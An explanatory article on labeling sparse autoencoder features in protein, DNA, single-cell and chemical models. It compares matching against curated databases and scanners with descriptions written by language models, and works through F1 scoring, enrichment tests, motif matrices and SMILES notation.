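# Labeling Model Internals with Domain Tools or with Language Model Explainers

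## Features, labels and the two ways of writing them

Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside neural networks. Much of their work now consists of splitting a network's internal activity into thousands of pieces, called features, and working out what each one responds to. A label is a written statement of what makes a feature switch on. Researchers have two main ways to get one. They can match the feature against a specialist tool, such as a database of known protein sites, or they can show a large language model some inputs on which the feature is active and ask for a description.

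These networks handle several kinds of data. Protein models read chains of amino acids, and DNA models read the four-letter genetic sequence. Single-cell models read measurements of how active each gene is in one cell. Chemical models read molecules, often written as character strings. Text models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, read and write ordinary language. The technique for extracting features is much the same for all of them. *PairSAE* (2026) lists earlier uses of it on text models, the protein model ESM-2 and the DNA model Evo 2.

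### Activations and superposition

A network processes its input in layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A token is a word or piece of a word in a text model and usually a single amino acid in a protein model. Each position in the list is, loosely, a neuron. For example, the smallest version of the protein model ESM-2 has six layers, each with 320 numbers per amino acid. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explains that ESM-2's developers hid about 15% of the amino acids in each protein and trained the model to predict them from the rest of the sequence.

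Labeling each neuron by what it responds to works badly because many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

A leading explanation goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data and found that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, as long as few features are active at once. They called this superposition. It causes interference, meaning that an attempt to read one feature also picks up traces of others.

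*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample in which two features are stored along perpendicular directions and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, although the directions still do not overlap. Whether or not superposition occurs, the practical advice is to look for directions in the activity rather than expect each neuron to mean one thing.

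### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each list of activations x as a sum:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here b is a fixed offset, d_i is the direction for feature i, and f_i(x) is how strongly feature i is active on this input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes feature activity, so nearly all the f_i are zero for any given token. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and it usually contains many more directions than there are neurons.

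A layer with two neurons is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose it has three directions spaced 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that Shi and colleagues also use. The directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), the offset b is (0.2, 0.1), and the layer produces x = (−0.8, 1.84).

Subtracting b from the activations leaves (−1, 1.74). The SAE's encoder then measures how far this vector points along each direction by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives about −1 for d₁, 2 for d₂ and −1 for d₃. The two negative values are interference. The encoder sets negative values to zero, which leaves f = (0, 2, 0), so only feature 2 is on. Rebuilding gives b + 2d₂ = (0.2, 0.1) + (−1, 1.74) = (−0.8, 1.84), the original activations.

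The first neuron responds to each of the three features, so someone studying that neuron alone would find it polysemantic. The scheme depends on sparsity, because if all three features were active with equal strength, their directions would cancel and the result would be the same as for an input with no active features. In a real SAE, training sets the encoder's weights and the reconstruction is only approximate.

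Real dictionaries are large. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) expanded the 320 neurons in each layer of the smallest ESM-2 into 10,240 features. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports 16,384 features for a layer of ESMC, a much bigger protein model, with exactly 64 active on each amino acid.

Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for a structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects the model's behavior related to that concept. Most papers on labeling apply it more loosely, to every SAE unit, whether or not anyone has shown that the model uses it.

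### Why nobody labels them all by hand

Training an SAE produces directions without labels. In Bricken and colleagues' study, one team member rated how well a single explanation fitted each unit at different strengths of activity, without knowing which units were neurons and which were features. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the scorer could not form a guess, while the median feature scored 12, meaning a confident and specific explanation. The work was slow, so it covered only 162 features and neurons, though the dictionary had 4,096 features.

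The smallest ESM-2 has 61,440 features across its six layers. If labeling each one took ten minutes, one person would need about five years of full-time work and would have to know a good deal of biochemistry. Text models can take even longer to label because their dictionaries can have millions of features.

Language models remove most of that labor. The usual method is to collect inputs that activate a feature and ask a standard language model what they have in common, as *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains for beginners. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) put the cost of their version at $200 per million features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Database matching is also automatic once someone has built the database.

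### One feature, two labels

Cysteine is an amino acid whose sulfur atom can bind a zinc ion. Many proteins use a small group of cysteines, often together with histidines, to hold a zinc ion that keeps part of the chain folded. Some features fire on these zinc-binding cysteines and stay near zero on most others. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, found four zinc features in Boltz-1, an open model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins.

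A database match would begin with Swiss-Prot, the human-reviewed part of the UniProt protein database, whose entries record which amino acids bind zinc. A program would compare where the feature fires with where each recorded kind of site occurs. *ProtSAE* (2025) describes the usual next step as scoring every pairing and taking the relevant concept as the interpretation. For the imagined feature, the result would be a term and a number, such as "binding site, zinc; F1 = 0.53". It would not explain why the model might represent zinc binding, and it could never include a site that the database does not record.

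A language model, given stretches of protein with marks on the amino acids where the feature fires, might write: "Fires on cysteines that coordinate zinc, usually in pairs with two residues between them, in the zinc-finger domains of DNA-binding proteins." (A residue is an amino acid in its place in the chain.) This description includes the spacing and the family of proteins, which the database term does not, but each extra detail could also be wrong. Jedryszek and Crook mention descriptions that refer to a motif at one end of the protein chain for a feature that is also present at the other end.

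### Precision, recall and F1

The number in the database label comes from counting. Suppose the test proteins contain 100,000 residues, and Swiss-Prot records 200 of them as zinc-binding cysteines. The feature fires on 100 residues, including 80 of those 200.

Precision is the share of firings that fall on the labeled pattern: 80 / 100 = 0.80. Recall is the share of the pattern on which the feature fires: 80 / 200 = 0.40. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one:

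F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.40 / (0.80 + 0.40) = 0.53

Plain accuracy would be useless here. A feature that never fired at all would agree with the database on 99.8% of residues.

A feature's F1 score can depend heavily on how hits are counted. Simon and Zou describe a feature that fires on just two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011 because every other residue in each domain counted as a miss. They kept counting precision by residue but switched to counting recall by domain, so that one correct firing anywhere in a domain is enough, and recall rose to 1.0. The same change would raise the zinc feature's F1 from 0.53 to 0.85 if the 200 cysteines formed 50 binding sites and the feature's 80 hits touched 45 of them, for a recall of 0.90. F1 scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers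 use the same counting method.

Using their version of the measure and a cutoff of 0.5, Simon and Zou matched up to 2,548 SAE features per layer to Swiss-Prot concepts, compared with at most 46 neurons. Part of that gap exists because the SAE has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. In the best layers, about 25% of features and 14% of neurons matched. Their control is more persuasive, because when they shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained SAEs of the same size on the shuffled model, no feature matched any of the biological concepts, although hundreds still corresponded to individual amino acids.

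### What there is to compare

Fidelity is how well a label predicts where a feature fires and where it does not, on inputs not used to write the label. Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a yes/no classifier. They stress the "no" cases because an SAE feature is silent on more than 99.99% of the relevant text. F1 also suits this use because it stays the same if the label's predictions and the feature's actual firings are swapped.

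A method's coverage is the share of a model's features that it can label to a stated standard. Simon and Zou found that Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of their features. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model adapted to fold proteins, reports 13.7% for one SAE. Both figures count features that passed a matching test. The ESMC paper reports descriptions for all 16,384 features, written by a team of GPT-5 agents, but this is full coverage only if the standard is having a description.

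Bias is a systematic skew in which features get labels or in what the labels mention. Databases are biased toward what biologists have already studied and recorded. Language models are biased too, and Jedryszek and Crook measured one such bias. They gave a language model several protein fragments on which a feature fired and one on which it did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The model scored 34.3%, slightly worse than the 36.3% scored by a crude rule that looked only at which amino acids were highlighted. A labeler with the same bias would call the imagined feature a cysteine detector, which is correct but omits the zinc.

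Both methods can produce false labels. A language model explainer can invent a label, which is a fluent description that the feature's behavior does not support. Many papers call this a hallucination. Domain tools can produce a chance match, in which a feature and a concept line up by luck because many pairs were tried or because the pattern was loose. Simon and Zou compared 10,240 features per layer with 433 concepts, which is more than four million pairs, and it would be surprising if none matched by chance, so they checked every match again on held-out proteins. *RumiFold* uses a different safeguard. It applies the same labeling rule to an untrained dictionary, where 1.1% of features passed.

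### Four positions

Some researchers favor using domain tools wherever they exist, because the resulting label refers to a recorded fact, anyone can recompute the score, and a bad match gets a low score.

People who prefer language models reply that domain tools leave most features unlabeled. In the Swiss-Prot results above, more than four in five features had no label. Some of those may be the interesting ones, since the database can't include patterns that biologists haven't yet described. For much of what a text model represents, there is no database at all.

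The two approaches can also be combined in several ways. Jedryszek and Crook had a language model write descriptions and then tested them against Swiss-Prot. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), who worked on text models, found free-form sentences vague and inconsistent. In *Semantic Regexes*, they replaced these sentences with a structured pattern language, which matched the accuracy of ordinary prose and gave shorter, more consistent labels.

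The last position is to trust neither kind of label without an intervention, which means changing or removing the feature inside the model and measuring the effect on the output. Liu and Deng (2026) argue in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that even an accurate description drawn from the inputs on which a feature fires is only a correlation, and doesn't show what the model would do differently with the feature switched off. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction in their scale of claims about features, where showing that information is present in the activations ranks at the bottom and showing that the network uses it ranks much higher. Jedryszek and Crook accept the point about their own zinc features. They write that the match with Swiss-Prot establishes an association with zinc binding, and that finding out whether Boltz-1 uses those features would take an intervention.

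## The case for domain tools: matching features to curated records

A researcher who uses Swiss-Prot to label a feature has to choose from terms that existed before the SAE did. They can't reword "zinc-finger region" until it fits the feature, and a feature that fits none of the terms gets no label. The score is a count, so another group with the same proteins and the same SAE should get the same number. Biologists decided which residues belong to each term, usually for reasons unrelated to neural networks.

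A fixed list also makes comparison easy. Researchers can score two layers, two models or two kinds of SAE against the same concepts and see which does better, without wondering whether one set of descriptions was just better written.

Expert review is a weaker guarantee in some databases than in others. In *From conservation scores to language models*, Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues (2026) review software that predicts whether a genetic variant causes disease. They report that earlier software predictions influenced some of the classifications in ClinVar, a public archive of such variants, and that developers then train and test new software on those classifications. A feature label based on such a record would partly measure one model's agreement with another.

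### Scoring ESM-2 against Swiss-Prot

Simon and Zou took 50,000 random Swiss-Prot proteins, each shorter than 1,024 amino acids, and converted their records into yes/no labels for individual residues. For concepts that cover a stretch of the chain, they also recorded which residues belong to the same stretch. They split the proteins evenly into validation and test sets. To exclude rare concepts, they kept only those with more than 10 separate domains or more than 1,500 residues in the validation set. This left 433 concepts, including catalytic sites, disulfide bonds, helices, signal peptides and many named domains.

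Someone still has to decide which annotations features are matched against. Swiss-Prot also records transmembrane regions and DNA-binding regions, but Simon and Zou left both out of the scoring. A feature that responded to membrane-spanning helices could at best have matched "helix".

A concept is either present or absent at a residue, while a feature's activation is a number, so matching them requires a threshold. The researchers rescaled each feature so that its highest activation across the 50,000 proteins equaled 1. They then tried five thresholds (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8), counting the feature as "on" above each one, and kept the threshold that gave the best F1 for each pair of feature and concept. The choice of threshold can change the label. If a feature is weakly active across a whole kinase domain and strongly active only at the binding site, a low threshold would match it to the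 domain and a high one to the site. The label should therefore include the threshold, since the term may be wrong for weaker activations.

With 10,240 features, 433 concepts and five thresholds, each layer produces about 22 million scores, and some of the best will be high by chance. Simon and Zou therefore took every feature-concept pair with an F1 above 0.5 on the validation half, scored those pairs again on the test half, and counted only the ones that stayed above 0.5.

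Testing on the second half catches flukes, but it can miss errors caused by related proteins. Proteins come in families with similar sequences, and an even split can put members of the same family in both halves. Suppose a feature responds to one family of enzymes, and most of the recorded examples of some binding site come from that family. The feature will match the binding site in both halves, even if it ignores the same kind of site in other proteins. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), who also trained SAEs on ESM-2, found both generic and family-specific features. The usual remedy, which Bulloni and colleagues call the gold standard for machine learning in biology, is to group proteins by sequence similarity (above 50%, for example) and keep each group entirely on one side of the split.

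### Counting by residue or by domain

The rule for counting recall can determine whether a feature gets a label. The clearest case is the previous section's feature for tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The test half contained 45 of these enzymes, and the feature fired on two residues in each and nowhere else. Its ordinary recall was 0.011, which implies that the domains average roughly 180 residues, or about 8,200 in total if each protein has one.

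Counting by residue:

precision = 90 / 90 = 1.0; recall = 90 / 8,200 = 0.011

F1 = 2 × 1.0 × 0.011 / (1.0 + 0.011) = 0.022

Counting precision by residue and recall by domain:

precision = 90 / 90 = 1.0; recall = 45 / 45 = 1.0

F1 = 2 × 1.0 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 1.0) = 1.0

With a cutoff of 0.5, the feature gets no label under the ordinary rule but a perfect score when counted by domain. Under the ordinary rule, even a feature with perfect precision needs a recall above one third to pass, so this one would have had to fire on about 60 residues in every domain. Counting by domain is better for finding features that detect a small part of a domain precisely, which the ordinary rule would throw out and a biologist might most want to see.

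But this changes what the label "tyrosine recombinase domain" means. A reader who expected activity across the domain would be wrong about 99% of its residues. The label means that the feature fires somewhere in every such domain and, at least in the test proteins, nowhere else. It doesn't specify which two residues the feature fires on, or why.

The adjusted rule also allows low precision. If a feature fires somewhere in every recorded domain, its recall is 1.0, and a precision just above one third is enough for an F1 of 0.5. Nearly two thirds of its firings could then fall outside the concept. Some of those may reflect gaps in Swiss-Prot rather than errors, and Simon and Zou did find a few such gaps, but the F1 cutoff alone can't distinguish gaps from errors.

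Three of Simon and Zou's features matched the beta-barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, a barrel-shaped part of certain proteins in the outer membrane of bacteria, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. When they looked at the proteins on which each feature fired most strongly, only the first was specific to these receptors. The other two responded to beta-barrels more broadly. If the lowest-scoring feature fired on every TonB-dependent receptor, an F1 of 0.611 would mean a precision of about 0.44, so more than half of its firings would be on something else. "Beta-barrel" would have been a better label for it, and its lower score is a sign that the term is too narrow. A list that showed only which terms passed, without their scores, would hide this problem.

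### What the matches add up to

The number of distinct concepts matched is more informative than the count of 2,548 features against 46 neurons, because it doesn't grow when several features match the same concept. Simon and Zou found 143 concepts among the SAE features and 15 among the neurons. Tyrosine recombinase is one of the 15, so the SAE wasn't needed to find it. Bulloni and colleagues give 2,309 features rather than 2,548, perhaps from a later version of the work, but the same 46 neurons and 143 concepts. The discrepancy makes little difference to the comparison.

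The SAEs had one advantage in this comparison besides their size. Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs for each layer with different settings and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot on a fifth of the validation proteins. The neurons went through no such selection. This difference favors the SAEs, but it is very unlikely to explain a gap of 143 to 15.

The 2,548 features match only 143 concepts, an average of about 18 features per concept, so the labels are much coarser than the features. In one group of kinase features, for example, one fired on a helix and a sheet just before the catalytic loop, and two others fired on different spots near the loop. Simon and Zou could tell them apart by viewing their activity on the protein's three-dimensional structure, but the Swiss-Prot term would not have been enough. This is probably common, because about two thirds of the 143 matched concepts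 are named domains, which are often long.

Coarse labels may be good enough for comparing models. In a later version of the paper, Simon and Zou report that ESM-2 with 650 million parameters captures substantially more concepts than the 8-million-parameter version used above. This comparison doesn't depend on any single label being precise.

### The same scoring on a DNA model

The argument for databases is even stronger for DNA models. A person can read twenty sentences that activate a text model's feature and guess what they share, but hardly anyone can do this with twenty DNA sequences. Biologists have spent decades annotating genomes, and researchers can use those annotations to label the features.

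Evo 2, a model built by the nonprofit Arc Institute, processes up to a million DNA letters at a time. *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes training an SAE on layer 26 of the 32 layers in the model's 7-billion-parameter version and scoring its features against known biological concepts with the domain-adjusted F1 from *InterPLM*. Some features fired on protein-coding sequences, some on genes for the RNA molecules that help build proteins, and some on DNA left behind by viruses. Others fired on stretches of DNA that code for helices or sheets in a protein. That last pattern would be hard to spot by reading raw sequence, because these structures form only after the cell has translated the DNA and the protein has folded.

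*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the comparison more systematic with a benchmark of human genome annotations. SAE features from Evo 2 beat the model's raw embeddings (its unprocessed activations) on 42 of 55 concept evaluations (76%). In 26 of them, the F1 was above 0.7. The SAE did not improve on the embeddings in the other 13 evaluations, so using one isn't always worth the effort.

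The benchmark also helps with choices that people would otherwise make by eye. Goodfire chose layer 26, fairly late in the model, because its features looked the most interesting on a first inspection. In the 2026 benchmark, features from intermediate layers did particularly well. Training the SAE on DNA from several species and on longer sequences also improved the recovery of human annotations. These differences would be hard to show convincingly without a fixed set of concepts.

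### Gene sets and the enrichment test

Single-cell models need a different kind of lookup, because a list of gene activities has no positions along a chain to annotate. Researchers can instead use gene sets, which are lists of genes known to take part in the same process, such as DNA replication. To label a feature, a researcher lists the genes on which it activates most strongly and checks whether genes from any set appear among them more often than expected by chance.

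Some overlap will occur by luck. The hypergeometric test gives the probability of an overlap at least as large as the observed one if someone had drawn the feature's genes at random. Let N be the number of genes in total, K the number in the pathway, n the number on the feature's list and k the overlap. Then

P(overlap ≥ k) = Σ C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n), summed over i from k up to the smaller of n and K

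C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The top of the fraction counts the lists with exactly i pathway genes, and the bottom counts all possible lists.

Suppose a feature's top 20 genes come from a set of 20,000, and 100 of the 20,000 belong to a pathway. A random list of 20 would contain 20 × 100 / 20,000 = 0.1 pathway genes on average. If the feature's list contains 5, the probability of a random list matching that is about 4 in 100 million.

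An overlap of two genes has a probability of about 0.004, so among 5,000 gene sets of this size, about 22 would share two or more genes with a random list. Researchers usually deal with this through the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They sort the m probabilities from smallest to largest, compare the one at rank r with 0.05 × r / m, and accept every match up to the last one whose probability falls below its limit. This keeps the expected share of chance matches among those accepted to about 5%. With 5,000 tests, a lone match needs a probability below 0.00001, which an overlap of five genes easily meets and an overlap of two does not.

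Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, applied this test to every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, two large single-cell models. For each feature, he took the 20 genes with the highest average activity and tested them against five databases of processes, pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation. Some of the results are convincing. One Geneformer feature has CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK among its top genes, and its label is the stage of the cell cycle leading into division. Another, whose top genes include RRM1, E2F1, MCM4, MCM6 and RAD51, matched DNA replication and repair, with significant results in all five databases.

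At least one term passed for 52.4% of Geneformer's 82,525 features and 31.0% of scGPT's 24,527. Kendiukhov suggests that the gap may come from the way scGPT encodes gene activity. But Geneformer's cells came from a single leukemia cell line, K562, while scGPT's were immune, kidney and lung cells, so the test can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the cells.

A significant match also doesn't determine which label a feature should get. Kendiukhov counts 336,067 significant pairs of feature and term in Geneformer, or nearly eight terms for each feature that has any. Choosing one takes judgment, and the probability may not reveal a mistake, because gene sets have names that suggest more than their members support. One Geneformer feature is labeled "B cell activation", and its top genes include SQSTM1 and JAK1. But K562 cells are not B cells. The test established only that the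 feature's genes overlap with a list that biologists compiled for B cells.

An enrichment score depends heavily on N, the total number of genes counted. If the model in the example could read only 2,000 genes, and all 100 pathway genes were among them, a random list would contain 1 pathway gene on average instead of 0.1. The same overlap of 5 would then have a probability of about 0.002, tens of thousands of times higher than before. So another group can recompute the score only if the first group reports which genes it counted.

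Real models can have even smaller gene lists. *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (Claye, Marschall and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of scGPT that reads 1,200 genes per cell. The average process in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalog of what genes do, includes only 3.6 of those genes.

Claye and colleagues also changed how genes get onto the list. A gene can be active in the cells where a feature fires without contributing to the firing. So they took a cell that activated the feature, found the most similar cells that didn't, and replaced the first cell's gene values with theirs, one gene at a time. The more the feature's activity fell after a swap, the higher the gene's score. They then ranked all the genes by score and ran gene set enrichment analysis, which is related to the test above but needs no top-20 cutoff and checks whether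 a pathway's genes cluster near the top of the ranking. This is an improvement because the label is now based on genes that affect the feature.

Claye and colleagues compared the enrichment results with the ratings of an immunology expert, who scored 20 features and 20 neurons from each of two models without knowing which were which. The features were more interpretable than the neurons according to both the expert and the enrichment analysis. But nearly half of the features had no interpretation from one or the other. Some of the expert's labels were cell types, such as "cytotoxic lymphocyte", which a catalog of biological processes isn't designed to supply. They conclude that enrichment restricts labels to what biologists have already organized into pathways. A larger collection of gene sets would at least help with cell types.

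### Building the vocabulary into training

All of these methods train the SAE first and look for matches afterward. *ProtSAE* instead starts with a vocabulary of named concepts, reserves m of the SAE's n features for them, and trains the other n − m without assigned concepts.

Each reserved feature has a small classifier that reads the protein model's activations and estimates the probability that its concept is present. The classifiers learn from annotations of protein function, using a dataset of 77,647 Swiss-Prot proteins. The reserved feature then looks along the same direction as its classifier, with only the scale free to change. The total quantity that training tries to reduce is

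L = reconstruction error + λ₁ × annotation error + λ₂ × axiom error

The axiom error is a penalty for breaking known relations between concepts, such as one function being a special case of another. Both λ weights were 1.

The SAE in *ProtSAE* tended to rebuild the activations from the free features and underuse the reserved ones. To prevent this, *ProtSAE* raises a reserved feature's activity to at least the average of the free features whenever a classifier gives that feature's concept a probability above 0.5.

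On protein function prediction, *ProtSAE* reached an Fmax (the best F1 at any threshold, averaged over proteins) of 0.579, compared with 0.444 for a standard SAE. A linear classifier on the original activations, without an SAE, scored 0.537, so training on the labels alone can account for about two thirds of the gain. The linear classifier scored slightly higher than *ProtSAE* on the area under the precision–recall curve, with 0.522 against 0.487.

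The developers also compared individual features with 15 Gene Ontology terms, using 5,000 proteins with the term and 5,000 without it for each one. The reserved features did much better than those of the ordinary SAEs. However, F1 scores tend to be high in a test like this because half of the examples are positive. Even a useless feature that fired on every protein would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1.0 and an F1 of 0.67. These scores shouldn't be compared with those in *InterPLM*, where most concepts are rare.

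*ProtSAE* loses some of the evidence that a match normally provides. When an ordinary SAE produces a feature that fits a Swiss-Prot term, the match reveals something about the protein model, because nothing in the SAE's training referred to Swiss-Prot. A reserved feature, however, is trained to match its concept. A high score shows that the concept can be read from the model's activations, which the plain classifier also shows, but not that the model treats the concept as a separate unit.

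One of *ProtSAE*'s own experiments also supports this. Letting the reconstruction error adjust the classifiers too improved reconstruction slightly but made concept prediction dramatically worse. The directions that best predict the named concepts evidently differ slightly from those that best reconstruct the model's activity, and *ProtSAE* prioritizes predicting the concepts. That seems reasonable for steering a protein model toward a known function, which *ProtSAE* also tested with some success. It is less suitable for finding out what the model learned, and the n − m free features still have no labels.

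## The case for domain tools: motif scanning, substructure search and parsers

When Swiss-Prot has no zinc-binding record for a cysteine, either the cysteine doesn't bind zinc or nobody has checked. A feature that fires there loses precision either way. Some domain tools avoid this problem because they compute an answer instead of looking one up. A program that searches DNA for a pattern, or a molecule for a chemical group, works on any input, even one nobody has studied, and if it finds nothing, the stated pattern isn't there.

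Researchers can therefore make their own test inputs, including sequences that no database has a record for. They can change one letter of a DNA sequence, rerun the tool, and see whether the feature's activity changes along with the tool's output.

The drawback of these tools is their limited scope. A motif scanner can show that a stretch of DNA looks like a protein's binding site, but not that the protein binds there in a living cell. That requires an experiment, and curated databases collect the results of such experiments.

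### Scoring a stretch of DNA

Cells switch genes on and off partly through transcription factors, which are proteins that attach to short stretches of DNA. These sites are usually 6 to 20 bases long, according to *The EM Algorithm and the Rise of Computational Biology* (2011). The sites for one protein are similar but not identical, and a motif describes what they have in common.

The standard way to write a motif down is a position weight matrix, which gives the probability of each base at each position. Here is an invented one for a site four bases long:

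| Base | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| G | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| T | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The log-odds score of a sequence compares these probabilities with how common each base is in general:

score = Σ log₂( p_i(b_i) / q(b_i) )

Here b_i is the base at position i, p_i(b_i) is its probability in the matrix, and q(b_i) is its background frequency. If all four bases are equally common, q is 0.25 for each. A matrix entry of 0.5 then adds 1 to the score, 0.25 adds nothing, and 0.125 subtracts 1.

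GATA: 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4

GATG: 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3

CCCC: −1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −4

A score of 4 means the sequence is 2⁴ = 16 times as likely under the motif model as under the background model. Adding the scores across positions assumes that the positions vary independently.

A scanner slides the matrix along the DNA, scores every window on both strands, and reports the windows above a threshold. *motifDiverge* (2014), which compares regulatory DNA in mice and humans, used matrices from JASPAR, an open library of binding motifs. It set the threshold to give a false-positive rate of 1%. "Absent" therefore means that no window scored above the threshold, and a motif as short as the one above would often score above it by chance.

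### From a feature to a named motif

One way to label a DNA feature is to scan the test sequences with every motif in a library and compute F1 scores, much as Simon and Zou did with Swiss-Prot terms. Another is to build a motif from the feature itself and look for a similar one in the library. This can be useful even when no similar motif is found, because the researcher still has an explicit matrix that predicts where the feature should fire.

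*A multi-modal neural network for learning cis and trans regulation* (2019) used the second method on a network that predicts how yeast responds to stress. The network's filters are small pattern detectors that slide along the DNA. For each filter, the researchers took the 100 segments with the highest activation and made a matrix of how often each base occurred at each position. If 50 of the 100 segments had a G in the first position, the matrix entry for G at that position would be 0.5. They then compared the matrices with a library of known yeast motifs. Some matched, and others appeared to be new. The same procedure works for an SAE feature.

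Counting by position requires the segments to line up. A feature in a DNA language model may fire a few bases before or after the pattern that activates it, so the top sequences may need to be aligned first, which motif finders such as MEME can do. A motif of length w can start at L − w + 1 places in a sequence of length L, so a 10-base motif has 91 possible starts in a 100-base sequence. MEME begins with a rough matrix, uses it to estimate how likely each start is, rebuilds the matrix with those estimates as weights, and repeats until the matrix barely changes.

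MEME returns a pattern even when the evidence for it is poor. *Diversity Preservation Recovers Transcription Factor Motifs Across Challenging Confounder Landscapes* (2026) requested ten motifs per run and used another program, TomTom, to check every one against known motifs, whether or not MEME had rated it significant.

TomTom compares two matrices column by column. *Deciphering the regulatory genome of Escherichia coli* (2020) explains that TomTom tries every offset between them and offers several measures of similarity, including Euclidean distance. The first column of the example matrix is (0.25, 0.125, 0.5, 0.125). Its distance from a library column of (0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1) is 0.12, while its distance from (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7), which is mostly T, is 0.72. TomTom then estimates how often a match this good would arise by chance. In the *E. coli* study, a motif from the control region of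 a gene called *ybjX* matched the known motif of the protein PhoP, which suggested that PhoP might regulate the gene.

The cutoff for a match matters. *DeepGeSeq*, a software package for DNA models, required a probability below 0.05 for a match when it named 920 motifs from two networks. That cutoff is loose for a search through hundreds of entries in a motif library without a correction for the number of comparisons.

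### What the motif tools found in DNA models

HyenaDNA is a small language model that reads the human genome one base at a time. Guan, He and Zhang (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, trained an SAE with 8,192 features on its third layer. They took their labels from JASPAR binding sites on human chromosome 14, dropped low-confidence sites, and marked each base as inside or outside a site. They counted a feature as on when its activation exceeded 0.15.

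Some features detected one of the four bases. Others corresponded to binding motifs, including two for zinc-finger proteins and one for a family of proteins involved in muscle development. Precision was relatively high for these features, but recall varied. Low recall is hard to interpret because the feature may be more selective than the JASPAR matrix, perhaps for good reason, or it may detect something else that overlaps with some of the sites. Guan and colleagues don't describe a test on held-out DNA or a comparison with a shuffled model, so their result is weaker evidence than Simon and Zou's for ESM-2.

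Borzoi is a larger model that predicts gene activity and related measurements from DNA. *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* started with features from SAEs trained on Borzoi's early convolutional layers, then looked for motifs that matched them. Motifs were a sensible target because these layers respond to short stretches of DNA. Using MEME and its companion programs, the researchers found hundreds of significant matrices that linked features to known binding sites. They also found features for RNA-binding proteins and for transposable elements, which are DNA sequences that can move or copy themselves around the genome.

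Other evidence is less encouraging. *Hidden State Genomics* covers all 24 layers of another DNA model, Nucleotide Transformer, and reports that matching features to reference maps of regulatory DNA gave inconsistent results from layer to layer. *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features* (Ali, 2026) found that naive matching against weight matrices produced hundreds of spurious features.

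Researchers can label more than motifs by combining several tools. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* combined the motif finder HOMER with Gene Ontology processes and ChromHMM, which sorts regions of the genome into types by their chemical marks. The resulting labels pointed to transcription factors that help determine what type a cell becomes.

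A precise label also gives researchers something to search for. *Decode-gLM* describes a feature in Nucleotide Transformer for the CMV enhancer, a sequence that a common virus uses to drive its genes. The feature was unexpected because the training data excluded viral genomes, and the researchers traced it to contamination in the reference databases. A vaguer label, such as "strong regulatory DNA", would probably not have prompted that investigation.

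### Writing molecules down and searching them

Chemical models that read strings usually read SMILES, a notation in which letters stand for atoms and most hydrogens are implicit. "=" marks a double bond and "#" a triple bond. Parentheses enclose a branch, and a pair of matching digits joins two atoms to close a ring. Lowercase letters mark atoms in aromatic rings, such as benzene. Ethanol is CCO, acetic acid is CC(=O)O, and benzene is c1ccccc1.

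A molecule can have many SMILES strings because the writer can start from any atom. Acetic acid, for example, can also be written as OC(=O)C. Chemistry software can convert every version to one "canonical" string by a fixed rule, and developers often train models only on canonical strings.

SMARTS is a related notation for searching. The SMARTS pattern [CX3](=O)[OX2H1] describes a carboxylic acid group, which is a carbon with three neighbors, double-bonded to one oxygen and single-bonded to another that carries a hydrogen. The search runs on the molecule's atoms and bonds, so it finds the group in both spellings of acetic acid. A plain text search for "C(=O)O" would miss the second spelling and wrongly match the ester CC(=O)OC.

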